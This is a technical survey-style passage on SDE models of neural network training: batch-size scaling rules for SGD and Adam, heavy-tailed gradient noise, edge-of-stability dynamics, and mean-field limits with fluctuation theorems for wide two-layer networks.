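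Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, recount that an earlier analysis suggested a square-root rule for SGD. Keeping the noise variance of each step, η²Σ, constant does require η to grow like √B. But the number of steps per epoch is proportional to 1/B, so the total descent in an epoch is proportional to η/B and the total noise variance to (η/B)². The linear rule preserves both because it keeps η/B constant.

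The rule fails when batches become too large. Li, Malladi and Arora predict the batch size at which this happens for networks whose loss does not change when all weights are scaled up by the same factor. Normalisation layers such as GroupNorm and BatchNorm give most of a network's weights this property. Training usually adds weight decay, a penalty ½λ|θ|² that pulls the weights towards zero.

Since the loss is constant along the ray from the origin through θ, every batch gradient g is perpendicular to θ. By Pythagoras' theorem, one step of SGD changes |θ|² to

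(1 − ηλ)²|θ|² + η²|g|².

Suppose training has reached an equilibrium. Let R be the average of |θ|², G the average of |∇L|², and S the average total variance of the gradient noise, which is the trace of Σ. The average of |g|² is then G + S, and the equilibrium conditions are

- for SGD, (2 − ηλ)λR = η(G + S);
- for the SDE, 2λR = ηS.

The SDE lacks the term G because its drift moves the weights θ along a sphere, which keeps their norm constant. A step of finite size moves along a tangent to the sphere, so it increases the norm of θ even without noise.

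Now suppose that R, G and S each differ between SGD and the SDE by a factor of at most C. Marking the SDE's values with a prime, we get

η(G + S) ≤ 2λR ≤ 2CλR′ = CηS′ ≤ C²ηS.

So G + S ≤ C²S, which gives the noise-to-signal condition S/G ≥ 1/(C² − 1). With C² = 2, the value Li, Malladi and Arora use in their experiments, the noise variance S must be at least as large as the squared gradient G. If it is smaller, the SDE has failed by this standard, but an SDE that meets the condition may still fail for another reason.

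Comparing SGD at two batch sizes in the same way shows that the linear rule can work only if r, the ratio of the batch sizes, is at most C²(1 + S/G), where S and G come from the run with the smaller batch. If a run with B = 64 has S/G = 9, and C² = 2, the rule can work up to r = 20 at most, or a batch of 1,280.

In experiments with several image networks, the rule failed close to the predicted batch size. Li, Malladi and Arora counted it as failing when the final test error was more than 20% above the lowest error at any batch size. For PreResNet-32, they predicted that the rule would fail at or below a batch size of 1,024, where SVAG's results also differed from SGD's. The second-order SDE contains the missing term G, so in principle it can avoid this failure. But SGD lost accuracy when the batch grew too large, while the first-order SDE did not, so the missing term does not seem to help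 the network generalise.

### A scaling rule without the SDE

The linear rule can hold even when the SDE is wrong. In an example by Li, Malladi and Arora, the gradient of each training example is a Poisson random number with mean 1, whatever the weights are. The sum over a batch of B examples is then Poisson with mean B, and a step with learning rate ηB moves the weight by −η times this sum. After T examples, the weight has moved by −η times a Poisson number with mean T, whether SGD processed the examples one at a time or all at once, so the linear rule is exact.

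The SDE replaces the Poisson number with a Gaussian one with the same mean and variance. For T = 4, the SDE moves the weight upwards in 2.3% of runs, which SGD never does. The drift and covariance are constant, so there is no discretisation error, and the whole difference between the SDE and SGD comes from the shape of the noise.

Lowering the learning rate and batch size together does not necessarily close the gap. A real batch has at least one example, but some noise distributions, including the Poisson, can be split into arbitrarily small independent parts, which allows fractional batches. For such noise, lowering η by a factor of l along the linear rule produces l times as many steps but leaves their total third moment unchanged, whereas under SVAG that total shrinks like 1/l.

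The result is an SDE driven by a Lévy process, a random process with independent increments that can jump, unlike Brownian motion. This does not contradict the weak approximation theorems, in which η goes to zero at a fixed batch size and the noise fades. Here the batch size shrinks too, so the noise keeps its strength and shape. The Lévy limit agrees with the usual SDE only if the noise is Gaussian.

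### The dispute over heavy tails

Poisson noise has finite variance. If the gradient noise had infinite variance, the problem would be more serious, because Σ and the usual SDE would not exist. Simsekli and colleagues (2019) argued that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian. For AlexNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10, they found that a histogram of the noise resembled an α-stable distribution more than a Gaussian. An α-stable distribution has infinite variance when α is below 2 and is Gaussian when α is 2.

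They estimated α by comparing sums with single values, since the sum of K independent α-stable numbers is typically K^(1/α) times as large as one of them. But they applied this method to the coordinates of the gradient noise, which need not be independent or identically distributed. Xie and colleagues (2021) objected to the assumption of identical distributions, and Li, Malladi and Arora proved that the estimator can return any value from 1 to 2 for Gaussian noise with correlated coordinates. By their formula, a million Gaussian coordinates with a correlation of 0.01 between each pair give an estimate of about 1.2.

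This undermines the measurement but does not prove that the noise has light tails. In their image experiments, Li, Malladi and Arora found that the estimated total variance stayed bounded as they took more samples. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2020), who found that the estimated variance for the language model BERT had not settled after ten million samples. Malladi and colleagues still considered the question open in 2022, because it is hard to estimate the moments of a distribution from samples.

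More recent work suggests that heavy tails have two separate causes, the data and the training dynamics. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that the heavy-tailed noise in language models comes largely from some words being much more frequent than others. Training dynamics can also produce heavy tails. The curvature of the loss varies from batch to batch, so SGD multiplies the weights by a random factor at each step, and products of random factors can have heavy tails even when no single factor is extreme.

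Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, looked for heavy tails in the losses of 256 copies of a small network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The tails grew heavier as the batches became smaller. Heavy tails across training runs are therefore not evidence that the gradient noise itself has infinite variance.

### SDEs for Adam, RMSprop and SignSGD

Language models are usually trained with adaptive methods, which rescale each coordinate of the gradient. RMSprop keeps a running average v of the squared gradient and divides the gradient by √v. Adam also averages the gradient itself, and AdamW adds weight decay as a separate step. The parameters β, which are close to 1, set how slowly these averages change.

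Dividing by √v changes the scaling rule. If the noise in a coordinate has standard deviation σ, much larger than the average gradient, then √v is about σ, and k steps move the weight by about −(kη/σ)∇L, with a noise variance of kη². To keep both the same when the batch size B changes, η must be proportional to 1/σ and k to 1/η². Since σ is proportional to 1/√B, increasing the batch size by a factor r means multiplying η by √r and dividing the number of steps by r. This is the square-root scaling rule.

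Malladi and colleagues derive this rule from an SDE. Let Σ₁ be the covariance of a single example's gradient, so that Σ = Σ₁/B, and let u = Bv. For RMSprop, their SDE is

dθ = −P⁻¹(∇L dt + σ₀√Σ₁ dW)

du = c(diag(Σ₁) − u) dt,

where P is the diagonal matrix with entries σ₀√u + ε₀. One step corresponds to a time of η², not η. The equation contains only three constants: σ₀ = η/√B, c = (1 − β)/η² and ε₀ = εη, where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Keeping them fixed means that 1 − β must grow by the factor r and ε must shrink by √r. For Adam, the noise enters the averaged gradient, which then moves the weights, and both β parameters follow the same rule.

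"On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms" proves that its SDEs for RMSprop and Adam are first-order weak approximations, with an error proportional to η². In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, increasing the batch from 256 to 8,192 under the square-root rule changed test accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. A version of SVAG for Adam tracked the original training closely.

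The derivation requires the noise to dominate the gradient. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues drop this requirement by letting v follow the squared gradient plus the noise variance. They simulated their SDEs directly for four small networks, including a transformer, and found that these SDEs tracked Adam and RMSprop better than those of Malladi and colleagues. They also propose a different rule for β in AdamW, which preserves the relative speeds of the weights and the running averages, and a bound on the final loss, rather than the whole SDE. When the batch grows by a factor of r, both rules multiply η by √r, but theirs multiplies 1 − β by √r rather than r. If the batch grows fourfold, a β of 0.9 becomes 0.8 under their rule and 0.6 under the earlier one. In tests on a language model with 160 million weights, they found that their rule might work better in practice.

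SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, shows most clearly how adaptive methods respond to noise. If the gradient coordinate is p and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average sign is erf(p/(√2σ)), where erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1. This gives the SDE

dθ = −erf(p/(√2σ)) dt + √η √(1 − erf²(p/(√2σ))) dW

for each coordinate. When p is much larger than σ, the sign is almost always right and the weight moves at constant speed. When p is small, the drift is about −0.80 p/σ, so more noise means slower descent. In SGD the noise does not affect the drift. Near a minimum, the long-run variance of the weights is roughly proportional to σ for SignSGD and to σ² for SGD.

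Heavy-tailed noise also matters less, because a sign is never larger than 1. When Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues replace the Gaussian noise with a Student's t distribution that has infinite variance, the coefficient drops only from 0.80 to 0.71, while SGD would diverge.

### Recent tests of the square-root rule

Since 2025, tests on language models have given mixed results. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the square-root rule to AdamW's weight decay. In its experiments, the best learning rate carried over between batch sizes only with the rule. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) cites language-model experiments with a fixed amount of data, in which the best learning rate grew roughly as the square root of the batch size for both AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser.

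*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that, for a model with 30 million weights, increasing the batch size from 1 to 1,024 raised the best learning rate for Adam only about threefold, not 32-fold as the square-root rule predicts. However, the full rule of Malladi and colleagues cannot cover such a wide range. If β₁, the parameter for the averaged gradient, starts at its usual value of 0.9, multiplying 1 − β₁ by more than 10 makes β₁ negative. In the experiments, 0.9 also worked well at every batch size. These results refute the square-root rule as general advice on learning rates, but they do not directly test the SDE behind it.

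The rule also has an upper limit on batch size. According to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the best learning rate for Adam starts to fall once the batch size passes a threshold that depends on the gradient noise. This fits the derivation, since √v no longer mainly measures noise when the batch is large. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar limit in models that generate several types of data. SDE-based scaling kept the loss constant up to a critical batch size. Above that size, the scaling broke down and larger batches used computation less efficiently.

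### Steps too long for the curvature

The SDE has another blind spot, which appears even without noise. On the loss ½hθ², where h is the curvature, gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηh at every step and diverges once h exceeds 2/η. The first-order SDE has no such limit. *On the Interaction of Batch Noise, Adaptivity, and Compression* (2025) points out that the second-order SDE is even more misleading, because it predicts faster convergence exactly where SGD diverges. The paper proposes reversing the sign of the second-order correction, which gives

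dθ = −∇L dt + (η/2)∇²L∇L dt + √(ηΣ) dW.

The table shows the factor by which each model multiplies the average of θ during one step.

| | ηh = 0.1 | ηh = 1 | ηh = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (exact) | 0.900 | 0 | −1.5 |
| First-order SDE | 0.905 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Second-order SDE | 0.900 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| SDE with reversed correction | 0.909 | 0.61 | 1.87 |

The reversed correction gives the right threshold because its drift vanishes at ηh = 2. This happens because, on a quadratic loss, it matches the average change in the loss during one step, divided by η. But it is a first-order approximation, and below the threshold it predicts the position less accurately than either standard SDE. The best equation therefore depends on whether the goal is to predict the weights' position or the stability of training.

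Noise lowers the threshold. If the curvature of a batch varies around its mean h with variance q, one step of SGD multiplies the average of θ² by (1 − ηh)² + η²q, apart from any noise that does not depend on θ. The average stays bounded if η is below 2h/(h² + q). Under the first-order SDE, the limit is 2h/q. In the earlier example with random curvature, where q = 1, the two limits nearly agreed at h = 0.01. At h = 10, SGD becomes unstable at η = 0.198, but the SDE becomes unstable only at η = 20.

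### Training at the edge of stability

Training tends to increase h, so it is hard to avoid this problem by keeping ηh small. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that under full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature of the loss rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. The loss still falls over longer periods, although not at every step. A smaller η often just lets the curvature rise further, so ηh ends up near 2 again, where an expansion in powers of ηh is of little use.

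With SGD, the largest curvature of the full loss levels off below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified a different quantity that does reach 2/η. Their "batch sharpness" measures the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient g:

E[gᵀH_B g] / E[|g|²],

where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of the batch loss. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, it rose to about 2/η and stayed there across a range of batch sizes and learning rates.

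SGD with a fixed learning rate always oscillates, so oscillation alone does not show that training is close to instability. To test for this, Andreyev and Beneventano increased the learning rate or reduced the batch size during training. Before batch sharpness had reached 2/η, the oscillations grew and settled at a new size, but after it had, the same change made the loss shoot up before recovering. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that SGD with momentum also trains at an edge of stability, in a way that depends on the batch size.

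Andreyev and Beneventano conclude that SDEs and SGD behave in qualitatively different ways. The difference is clearest for SDEs with constant noise, which ignore differences in curvature between batches. An SDE with the full Σ(θ) includes part of this effect, as Schmid and Murray note, but still lacks the term that makes large steps unstable. The good results with SVAG do not contradict this conclusion, because they are mostly comparisons of accuracy, and two processes can reach the same accuracy in regions of different curvature.

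Schmid and Murray propose to follow the mean and covariance of the weights over many runs instead of a single random path. In a direction with curvature h, one full-batch step multiplies the variance by (1 − ηh)², so per unit of time the variance changes at the relative rate −2h + ηh². The SDE has only the first term and omits the second, which makes the variance grow when h exceeds 2/η. The growing spread pushes the mean towards regions of lower curvature, which explains how training can stay near this threshold without diverging.

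In Schmid and Murray's tests with handwritten digits, these equations predicted the total variance to within 10% at low and moderate noise, but failed when small batches produced heavy tails. Schmid and Murray compared the predicted learning curves with gradient flow rather than the SDE, and their networks had at most a few thousand weights, so the equations' advantage over the SDE in large networks is unknown. The full-batch curvature stays below 2/η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives this gap from noise along the sharpest direction, while Schmid and Murray argue that noise in other directions matters too.

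Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the same behavior in language models with up to 787 million weights, trained with AdamW. At various points in training, they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation. Directions with negative curvature appeared in every training run and make the quadratic model diverge at any learning rate, so they removed the effect of these directions and then simulated further steps at different learning rates. At most of these points, the simulation stayed bounded at the actual learning rate but diverged at a slightly higher one, for example 20% higher, while real training remained stable.

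The edge disappeared when the learning rate became small enough, for example near the end of training, or when the batch size was below a threshold that rose with the critical batch size. The SDE is therefore most credible for small batches and late in training. Even then, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck picture of a noisy pull towards a minimum fails in some directions because of the negative curvature.

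## Very wide two-layer networks: a deterministic limit and the fluctuations around it

The comparisons so far kept the width N fixed. In the mean-field scaling with a constant learning rate η, the gradient noise averages out as N grows, and the distribution of the neurons' weights follows a deterministic equation. A finite-width network deviates from this limit by order 1/√N. Theorems published between 2018 and 2026 describe both the limit and the deviations.

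### Neurons as interacting particles

Let θᵢ = (aᵢ, wᵢ) be the weights of neuron i and ψ(x; θᵢ) = aᵢφ(wᵢ·x) its contribution, so the output is f(x) = (1/N) ∑ᵢ ψ(x; θᵢ). Mei and colleagues expand the squared loss into terms that involve one neuron or two. With E for an average over the data, the loss ½E[(y − f(x))²] equals

L = ½E[y²] + (1/N) ∑ᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/2N²) ∑ᵢ∑ⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ),

where V(θ) = −E[y ψ(x; θ)] and U(θ, θ′) = E[ψ(x; θ) ψ(x; θ′)].

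Physicists write the energy of N interacting particles in the same form. V is low for a neuron whose contribution correlates with the correct answer y, and U is high for two neurons that make nearly the same contribution. Descending this energy moves neurons towards useful positions and pushes similar neurons apart. The other neurons affect neuron i only through their average contribution, which is the output f.

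### The limiting transport equation

For any distribution ρ of neurons, let f_ρ(x) be the average of ψ(x; θ) over ρ. One step of SGD moves a neuron at θ by η/N times a random vector, whose average is

v(θ; ρ) = E[(y − f_ρ(x)) ∇ψ(x; θ)].

Let one unit of time t stand for N steps. As N goes to infinity, the distribution of the neurons converges to a solution ρₜ of

∂ρ/∂t = −η ∇·(ρ v(θ; ρ)).

This is a transport equation with no diffusion term. It is nonlinear because the velocity field ηv depends on ρ. A single neuron follows dθ/dt = ηv(θ; ρₜ), and its only randomness is its starting point.

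Other groups derived this limit at about the same time as Mei and colleagues. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018) proved a version of it in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks: A Law of Large Numbers*, and Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden obtained it by formal asymptotic arguments. In *Law of Large Numbers and Central Limit Theorem*, Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2024) later proved it for batches of any size and replaced several steps in Sirignano and Spiliopoulos's proofs that they considered unsatisfactory. All of these proofs assume fresh, independent examples at every step.

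The loss is a convex function of ρ, because f_ρ is linear in ρ. Mei and colleagues explain why a wide network may still not reach the global minimum. Neurons move continuously, so they cannot jump between separate regions. If they occupy two such regions and never leave them, the share in each stays constant, even if the best distribution requires a different split.

Mei and colleagues tested the equation on a network with 800 neurons. The network had to classify 40-dimensional points by which of two Gaussian distributions they came from, where the distributions had the same centre but standard deviations of 1.8 and 0.2. Because the problem looks the same in every direction, the equation reduces to one for the length of a neuron's weight vector. Its numerical solution closely matched the histograms from SGD.

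Their error bounds require N to be much larger than the number of weights per neuron, p, and the step η/N to be much smaller than 1/p. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) replaced these bounds with ones that do not depend on the dimension. It also covers unbounded output weights, which the 2018 bounds exclude.

### Why the gradient noise disappears

Descours and colleagues follow the average of a smooth function g over all the neurons, (1/N) ∑ᵢ g(θᵢ), through Nt steps of SGD:

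1. An example (x, y) pushes this average at the rate Q(x, y) = (y − f(x)) · (1/N) ∑ᵢ ∇g(θᵢ)·∇ψ(x; θᵢ). One step changes the average by η/N times the mean of Q over the batch, plus a remainder of order 1/N² due to the curvature of g.
2. The expected part of each change is of order 1/N. Over Nt steps it adds up to a movement of order one, which the transport equation describes.
3. The random part of each change has a variance of at most C/N² for some constant C. The examples are fresh, so the random parts of different steps are uncorrelated and their variances add up to at most Nt × C/N² = Ct/N.
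4. The remainders add up to order Nt × 1/N², or t/N.

The randomness in the initial weights averages out over the neurons. The noise from sampling batches averages out only over the training steps, because all neurons share each batch.

A network of linear neurons shows both effects in a case we can solve. Each neuron has a single weight θᵢ, and the output is f = (1/N) ∑ᵢ θᵢ for every input. The labels have mean 0 and variance 1, and the initial weights are independent with mean 1 and variance 1. A batch with mean label ȳ changes every weight by the same amount, (η/N)(ȳ − f). The distribution of the weights therefore keeps its shape and slides towards zero. For large N, the output has mean e^(−ηt) and variance

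(1/N) [e^(−2ηt) + (η/2B)(1 − e^(−2ηt))],

up to smaller corrections. The first term comes from the initial weights and the second from the batches. With η = B = t = 1, the mean is 0.37. The standard deviation is 0.075 for N = 100 and 0.0075 for N = 10,000.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos conclude from their theorems that the number of training steps should be of the same order as the number of neurons. The deterministic limit does not require this. Mei and colleagues choose the step ε = η/N independently of the width N and require only that ε goes to zero as N goes to infinity. In the linear example, the initial weights then contribute a variance of order 1/N, and the batches contribute a variance of order ε/B. The two stay comparable only when ε is proportional to 1/N.

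### Propagation of chaos

The neurons start out independent, but training couples them through the shared error y − f(x). In a wide network, f(x) is almost deterministic, so each neuron responds to a nearly deterministic error and is barely affected by any other individual neuron. In the limit, any fixed group of m neurons behaves like m independent copies of the single neuron described above. Mathematicians call this propagation of chaos because the neurons' initial independence, or "chaos", carries over to later times in training.

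In the linear example, the covariance between the weights of two neurons is approximately

(1/N)(1 − e^(−2ηt))(η/2B − 1).

The term −1 appears because a neuron that starts too high raises the output, and training then lowers all the others. The term η/2B comes from the shared noise of the batches. Both contributions vanish as N grows, but summed over about N² pairs of neurons, they still affect the variance of the output. With η = B = t = 1, the variance is 0.57/N, whereas independent neurons would give 1/N. Propagation of chaos therefore does not justify treating all N neurons as independent when computing fluctuations.

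De Bortoli and colleagues also prove a rate of convergence for their continuous-time model, in which η is proportional to N^β. Their Theorem 1 covers the noiseless case, β below 1. It compares m neurons of the finite network with m neurons that have the same initial weights but follow the deterministic limit. For a constant learning rate, the largest squared distance between the two groups up to time T is, on average, at most

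C (N^(−(1−β))/B + 1/N),

where C depends on m and T but not on N, B or β. Time is measured here in units of N/η steps. If the learning rate decays during training like time to the power −α, the exponent 1 − β becomes (1 − β)/(1 − α), so the first term shrinks faster with N.

The table shows the square root of the expression in brackets, which gives the typical distance up to the unknown factor √C.

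| | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0, B = 1 | 0.045 | 0.0045 |
| β = 1/2, B = 1 | 0.18 | 0.056 |
| β = 1/2, B = 100 | 0.036 | 0.0065 |

At β = 0, making the network 100 times wider reduces the bound on the distance tenfold. At β = 1/2 with a batch of one, the same change reduces it only about threefold. A larger batch offsets most of this difference until the 1/N term dominates.

De Bortoli and colleagues leave the extension to discrete SGD to future work. Their model gives each neuron independent noise, which does not change the deterministic limit but does change the fluctuations around it. At β = 0, the noise gives each neuron a variance of order 1/(NB). Averaging over neurons reduces the effect of this independent noise on the output to order 1/(N²B), which is negligible beside the effect of the initial weights. If the noise were shared through a common batch, its effect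 would stay at order 1/(NB), so the model misses the batches' contribution to the leading fluctuations.

### The central limit theorem

To study the fluctuations, we magnify the difference between the finite network and its limit. Let ρₜᴺ be the distribution of the N neurons at time t and define

ζₜ = √N (ρₜᴺ − ρₜ).

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks: A Central Limit Theorem*, proved that ζ converges in distribution as N grows when the batch size is one. Descours and colleagues extended the theorem to larger batches and batches of random size.

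Write ⟨g, ζ⟩ for the integral of g against ζ, and f_ζ(x) = ⟨ψ(x; ·), ζ⟩ for the resulting deviation of the output. The limit satisfies the linear equation

d⟨g, ζ⟩ = η⟨∇g·v(·; ρₜ), ζ⟩ dt − ηE[f_ζ(x) ⟨∇g·∇ψ(x; ·), ρₜ⟩] dt + d⟨g, M⟩.

The first term carries the deviation along with the neurons. The second term is feedback: a deviation in the output changes the error, and the error changes the velocity of every neuron. The third term is the noise of the batches. M is a Gaussian process with independent increments, and the variance of ⟨g, M⟩ up to time t is

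(η²/B) ∫₀ᵗ Var[Qₛ(x, y)] ds,

where Qₛ is the push from a single example, as defined above, with ρₛ in place of the finite network. If the batch size is random, the average of 1/B replaces 1/B. When the limiting network fits every example exactly, Qₛ is zero and the batches add no further noise of this order.

The equation's initial condition ζ₀ is random because the initial weights are random. By the ordinary central limit theorem, ⟨g, ζ₀⟩ is Gaussian, with the same variance as g(θ) for a single initial neuron θ.

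Descours and colleagues also allow independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation N^(−c), to be added to every neuron at every step. Over Nt steps this adds a variance of N^(1−2c)t to each neuron, which vanishes in the limit if c is above 1/2. The central limit theorem magnifies deviations by √N, so N^(3/2−2c) must also vanish, which requires c above 3/4. At c = 3/4, the magnified average of the squared weights gains a term proportional to t, which was visible in simulations with 20,000 neurons. At c = 1/2, the noise adds a diffusion term to the limiting equation itself, as in mean-field Langevin dynamics.

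### Smoothness, boundedness and time

| | Neurons | Data | Initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, both theorems | φ and all its derivatives are bounded | Bounded inputs and labels | Independent and bounded |
| De Bortoli and colleagues, Theorem 1 | ψ and its first three derivatives in the weights are bounded for each input. Output weights are fixed | Finite moments of the bounds on ψ and the loss | Independent, with finite variance |
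| Descours and colleagues, deterministic limit | ψ and all its derivatives are bounded | Labels with many finite moments | Independent, with many finite moments |
| Descours and colleagues, central limit theorem | Same as above | Same as above, and the batch size settles down during training | Independent and bounded |

For a neuron with 11 weights, Descours and colleagues require the labels to have finite moments up to order 480. Bounded and Gaussian labels satisfy this condition. The smoothness requirements are also high because ζ becomes very irregular in the limit and only makes sense when integrated against very smooth functions. For the same neuron, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos use test functions with at least 25 square-integrable derivatives. ReLU is unbounded and has a kink, so it satisfies none of the conditions on neurons in the table.

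Requiring ψ itself to be bounded also rules out the usual trainable output weights, because aφ(w·x) grows without limit as a grows. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos avoid this by assuming that the data and initial weights are bounded. The weights then stay in a bounded region up to a fixed time T, although this region may grow with T.

In every case, the comparison with the limit holds over a fixed span of time, which means a number of steps proportional to N. It does not guarantee that a wide network stays close to its limit if training continues indefinitely. The limit's long-run behavior is also hard to determine. Its loss never increases, and earlier work had shown that, under certain conditions, if ρₜ converges, it converges to a minimiser of the loss. In 2024 Descours and colleagues called proving that ρₜ converges a difficult open problem.

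### The variance of a trained network's output

The central limit theorem defines the fluctuations through an equation but does not give their variance directly. Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks*, solved the equation. They proved that ζ is a Gaussian process with mean zero and derived its covariance. For the output at an input x after training for a time t, their result is

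N · Var f(x) → Var[g₀(θ)] + (η²/B) ∫₀ᵗ Var[Qₛ] ds,

where θ is an initial neuron and Qₛ is now computed with a function gₛ that changes over time. This function starts from g_t(θ) = ψ(x; θ) at the end of training and follows a transport equation backwards:

∂g/∂s + η∇g·v(θ; ρₛ) − ηE[⟨∇g·∇ψ(x′; ·), ρₛ⟩ ψ(x′; θ)] = 0,

where the average E runs over training inputs x′. The value gₛ(θ) measures how much a small surplus of neurons at θ at time s changes the final output.

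In the linear example, gₛ(θ) is e^(−η(t−s))θ plus a constant. The effect of an early disturbance fades because later training corrects it. Inserting gₛ into the formula gives the same variance as the direct calculation above.

Neither ρₛ nor gₛ depends on the batch size B, so a larger batch reduces the formula's second term in proportion to 1/B and leaves the first unchanged. In the linear example with η = t = 1, raising B from 1 to 10 lowers N · Var f from 0.57 to 0.18, and no batch size can lower it below 0.14. In 2024 Descours and colleagues could prove the factor 1/B only for the driving noise M and relied on simulations for the total variance. They trained 1,000 networks of 800 neurons for each batch size and found that the average length of the weight vectors varied less between networks as B rose from 1 to 20. The variance of an average output weight fell similarly in ReLU networks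 with 10,000 neurons trained on handwritten digits, although the theorem does not cover these networks.

The 2026 proof also fills a gap in the 2024 proof by showing that the batch noise M is independent of the initial deviation ζ₀. Splitting the variance into two terms requires this independence, as does the uniqueness argument in the central limit theorem.

Descours and colleagues tested the variance formula on a regression problem with y = x³ plus a little noise. They independently trained 20,000 networks, each with 2,000 tanh neurons, for 20,000 steps with a batch size of 20. The spread of the outputs gave a reference variance with a relative error below 1%. They then computed the variance from the formula at 25 inputs, approximating ρₛ with a single network of 10,000 neurons, and repeated this with 16 such networks. The two variance curves agreed well in shape. Descours and colleagues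 attribute the remaining differences mainly to the randomness of the 10,000-neuron networks.

Practitioners often estimate the uncertainty of a prediction by training several networks from different starting points, known as a deep ensemble, and measuring how much their outputs differ. In principle the formula can replace this repeated training with one calculation. In the test, however, each neuron had only two weights, and the calculation solved the backward equation on a grid over their possible values. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of weights per neuron, so networks with many inputs would need a different method.

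The formula also covers only the uncertainty caused by random initial weights and batches, which make networks trained in the same way differ. These differences go to zero as N grows, even if the limiting network makes poor predictions. A small variance therefore means only that another network trained in the same way would give a similar answer.

### Losses and other nonlinear quantities

The output is linear in the distribution of the neurons, but many other quantities of interest, including the loss, are not. Descours and Lacour (2026), in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, extend the central limit theorem to them with the delta method, a standard tool of statistics that replaces a smooth function by its linear approximation. If a quantity F depends differentiably on the distribution, then at any fixed time t

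√N (F(ρₜᴺ) − F(ρₜ)) → F′(ρₜ)[ζₜ],

where F′(ρₜ)[ζₜ] is the derivative of F in the direction ζₜ. The limit is again Gaussian. When an average of a smooth function over the neurons can represent the derivative, the variance formula above applies to it. The assumptions are those of the 2024 central limit theorem.

For the squared loss, the derivative is −E[(y − f(x)) f_ζ(x)]. In the linear example, the loss is ½ + ½f², and with η = B = t = 1 its standard deviation across networks of 10,000 neurons is about 0.003. Late in training, f and the derivative both approach zero. The Gaussian limit then has almost no variance, and the fluctuations of the loss shrink to order 1/N, a scale the theorem does not describe.

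Descours and Lacour's own example estimates how fast heat spreads through a material. A network learns the temperature u as a function of time and position from measurements. In a uniform material, the heat equation ∂u/∂t = λΔu relates the rate of change of the temperature to its spatial curvature Δu, and λ is the thermal diffusivity. Fitting λ to the trained network by least squares gives a ratio of two averages:

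λ = ∫ (∂u/∂t) Δu / ∫ (Δu)².

The estimate from a network of width N therefore differs from the infinite-width value by a Gaussian amount of order 1/√N, unless Δu is zero everywhere in the limiting network.

They also ask when a set of observations determines another quantity. Suppose the observations detect the same number of independent directions of change at every distribution near a given one. Then, near that distribution, the quantity is a differentiable function of the observations exactly when every small change that leaves the observations the same to first order also leaves the quantity the same to first order. In the heat example, the two integrals determine λ, even though they are far from enough to recover the distribution of the neurons' weights.

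## When gradient noise survives at infinite width

Gradient noise survives at infinite width if the learning rate η grows in proportion to the width N. De Bortoli and colleagues derive an SDE for this case in which every neuron has its own noise, whereas in SGD all neurons share the same batches. At infinite width, this difference determines whether the trained network's output is random.

### Learning rates that grow with the width

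Let η = γN^β, where γ is a positive constant and β lies between 0 and 1. Because the output contains the factor 1/N, one step of SGD with a batch of one moves a neuron at θ by

ε [v(θ; ρ) + ξ(θ; ρ, x, y)], with ε = η/N = γN^(β−1).

Here ρ is the current distribution of the neurons, v is the average velocity from the previous section, and ξ is the gradient noise that the example (x, y) causes at θ. The covariance between the noise of neurons at θ and θ′ is Γ(θ, θ′) = E[ξ(θ)ξ(θ′)ᵀ]. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides this covariance by B.

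One unit of time now stands for 1/ε steps. During that time the average movement adds up to 1/ε × εv = v, whatever the value of β. The noise adds a variance of

1/ε × ε²Γ(θ, θ)/B = γN^(β−1) Γ(θ, θ)/B.

For β below 1, the noise variance goes to zero as the width N grows, and each neuron follows a noiseless equation in the limit. At β = 1, the factor N^(β−1) in the variance equals 1, so the variance is the same at every width.

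De Bortoli and colleagues treat the noise as roughly Gaussian and model the network by N equations,

dθᵢ = v(θᵢ; ρᴺ) dt + √(ε/B) Γ(θᵢ, θᵢ)^½ dWᵢ,

where ρᴺ is the distribution of the N neurons and the Brownian motions W₁, …, W_N are independent. Their Theorem 2 covers β = 1. As N goes to infinity, any fixed group of neurons behaves like independent solutions of the McKean–Vlasov equation

dθ = v(θ; ρₜ) dt + √(γ/B) Γ(θ, θ)^½ dW, where ρₜ is the distribution of θ at time t.

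One way to solve such an equation is to guess how ρₜ changes over time, solve the resulting ordinary SDE, compute the distribution of its solution, and repeat with that distribution as the new guess until the guess and the computed distribution agree.

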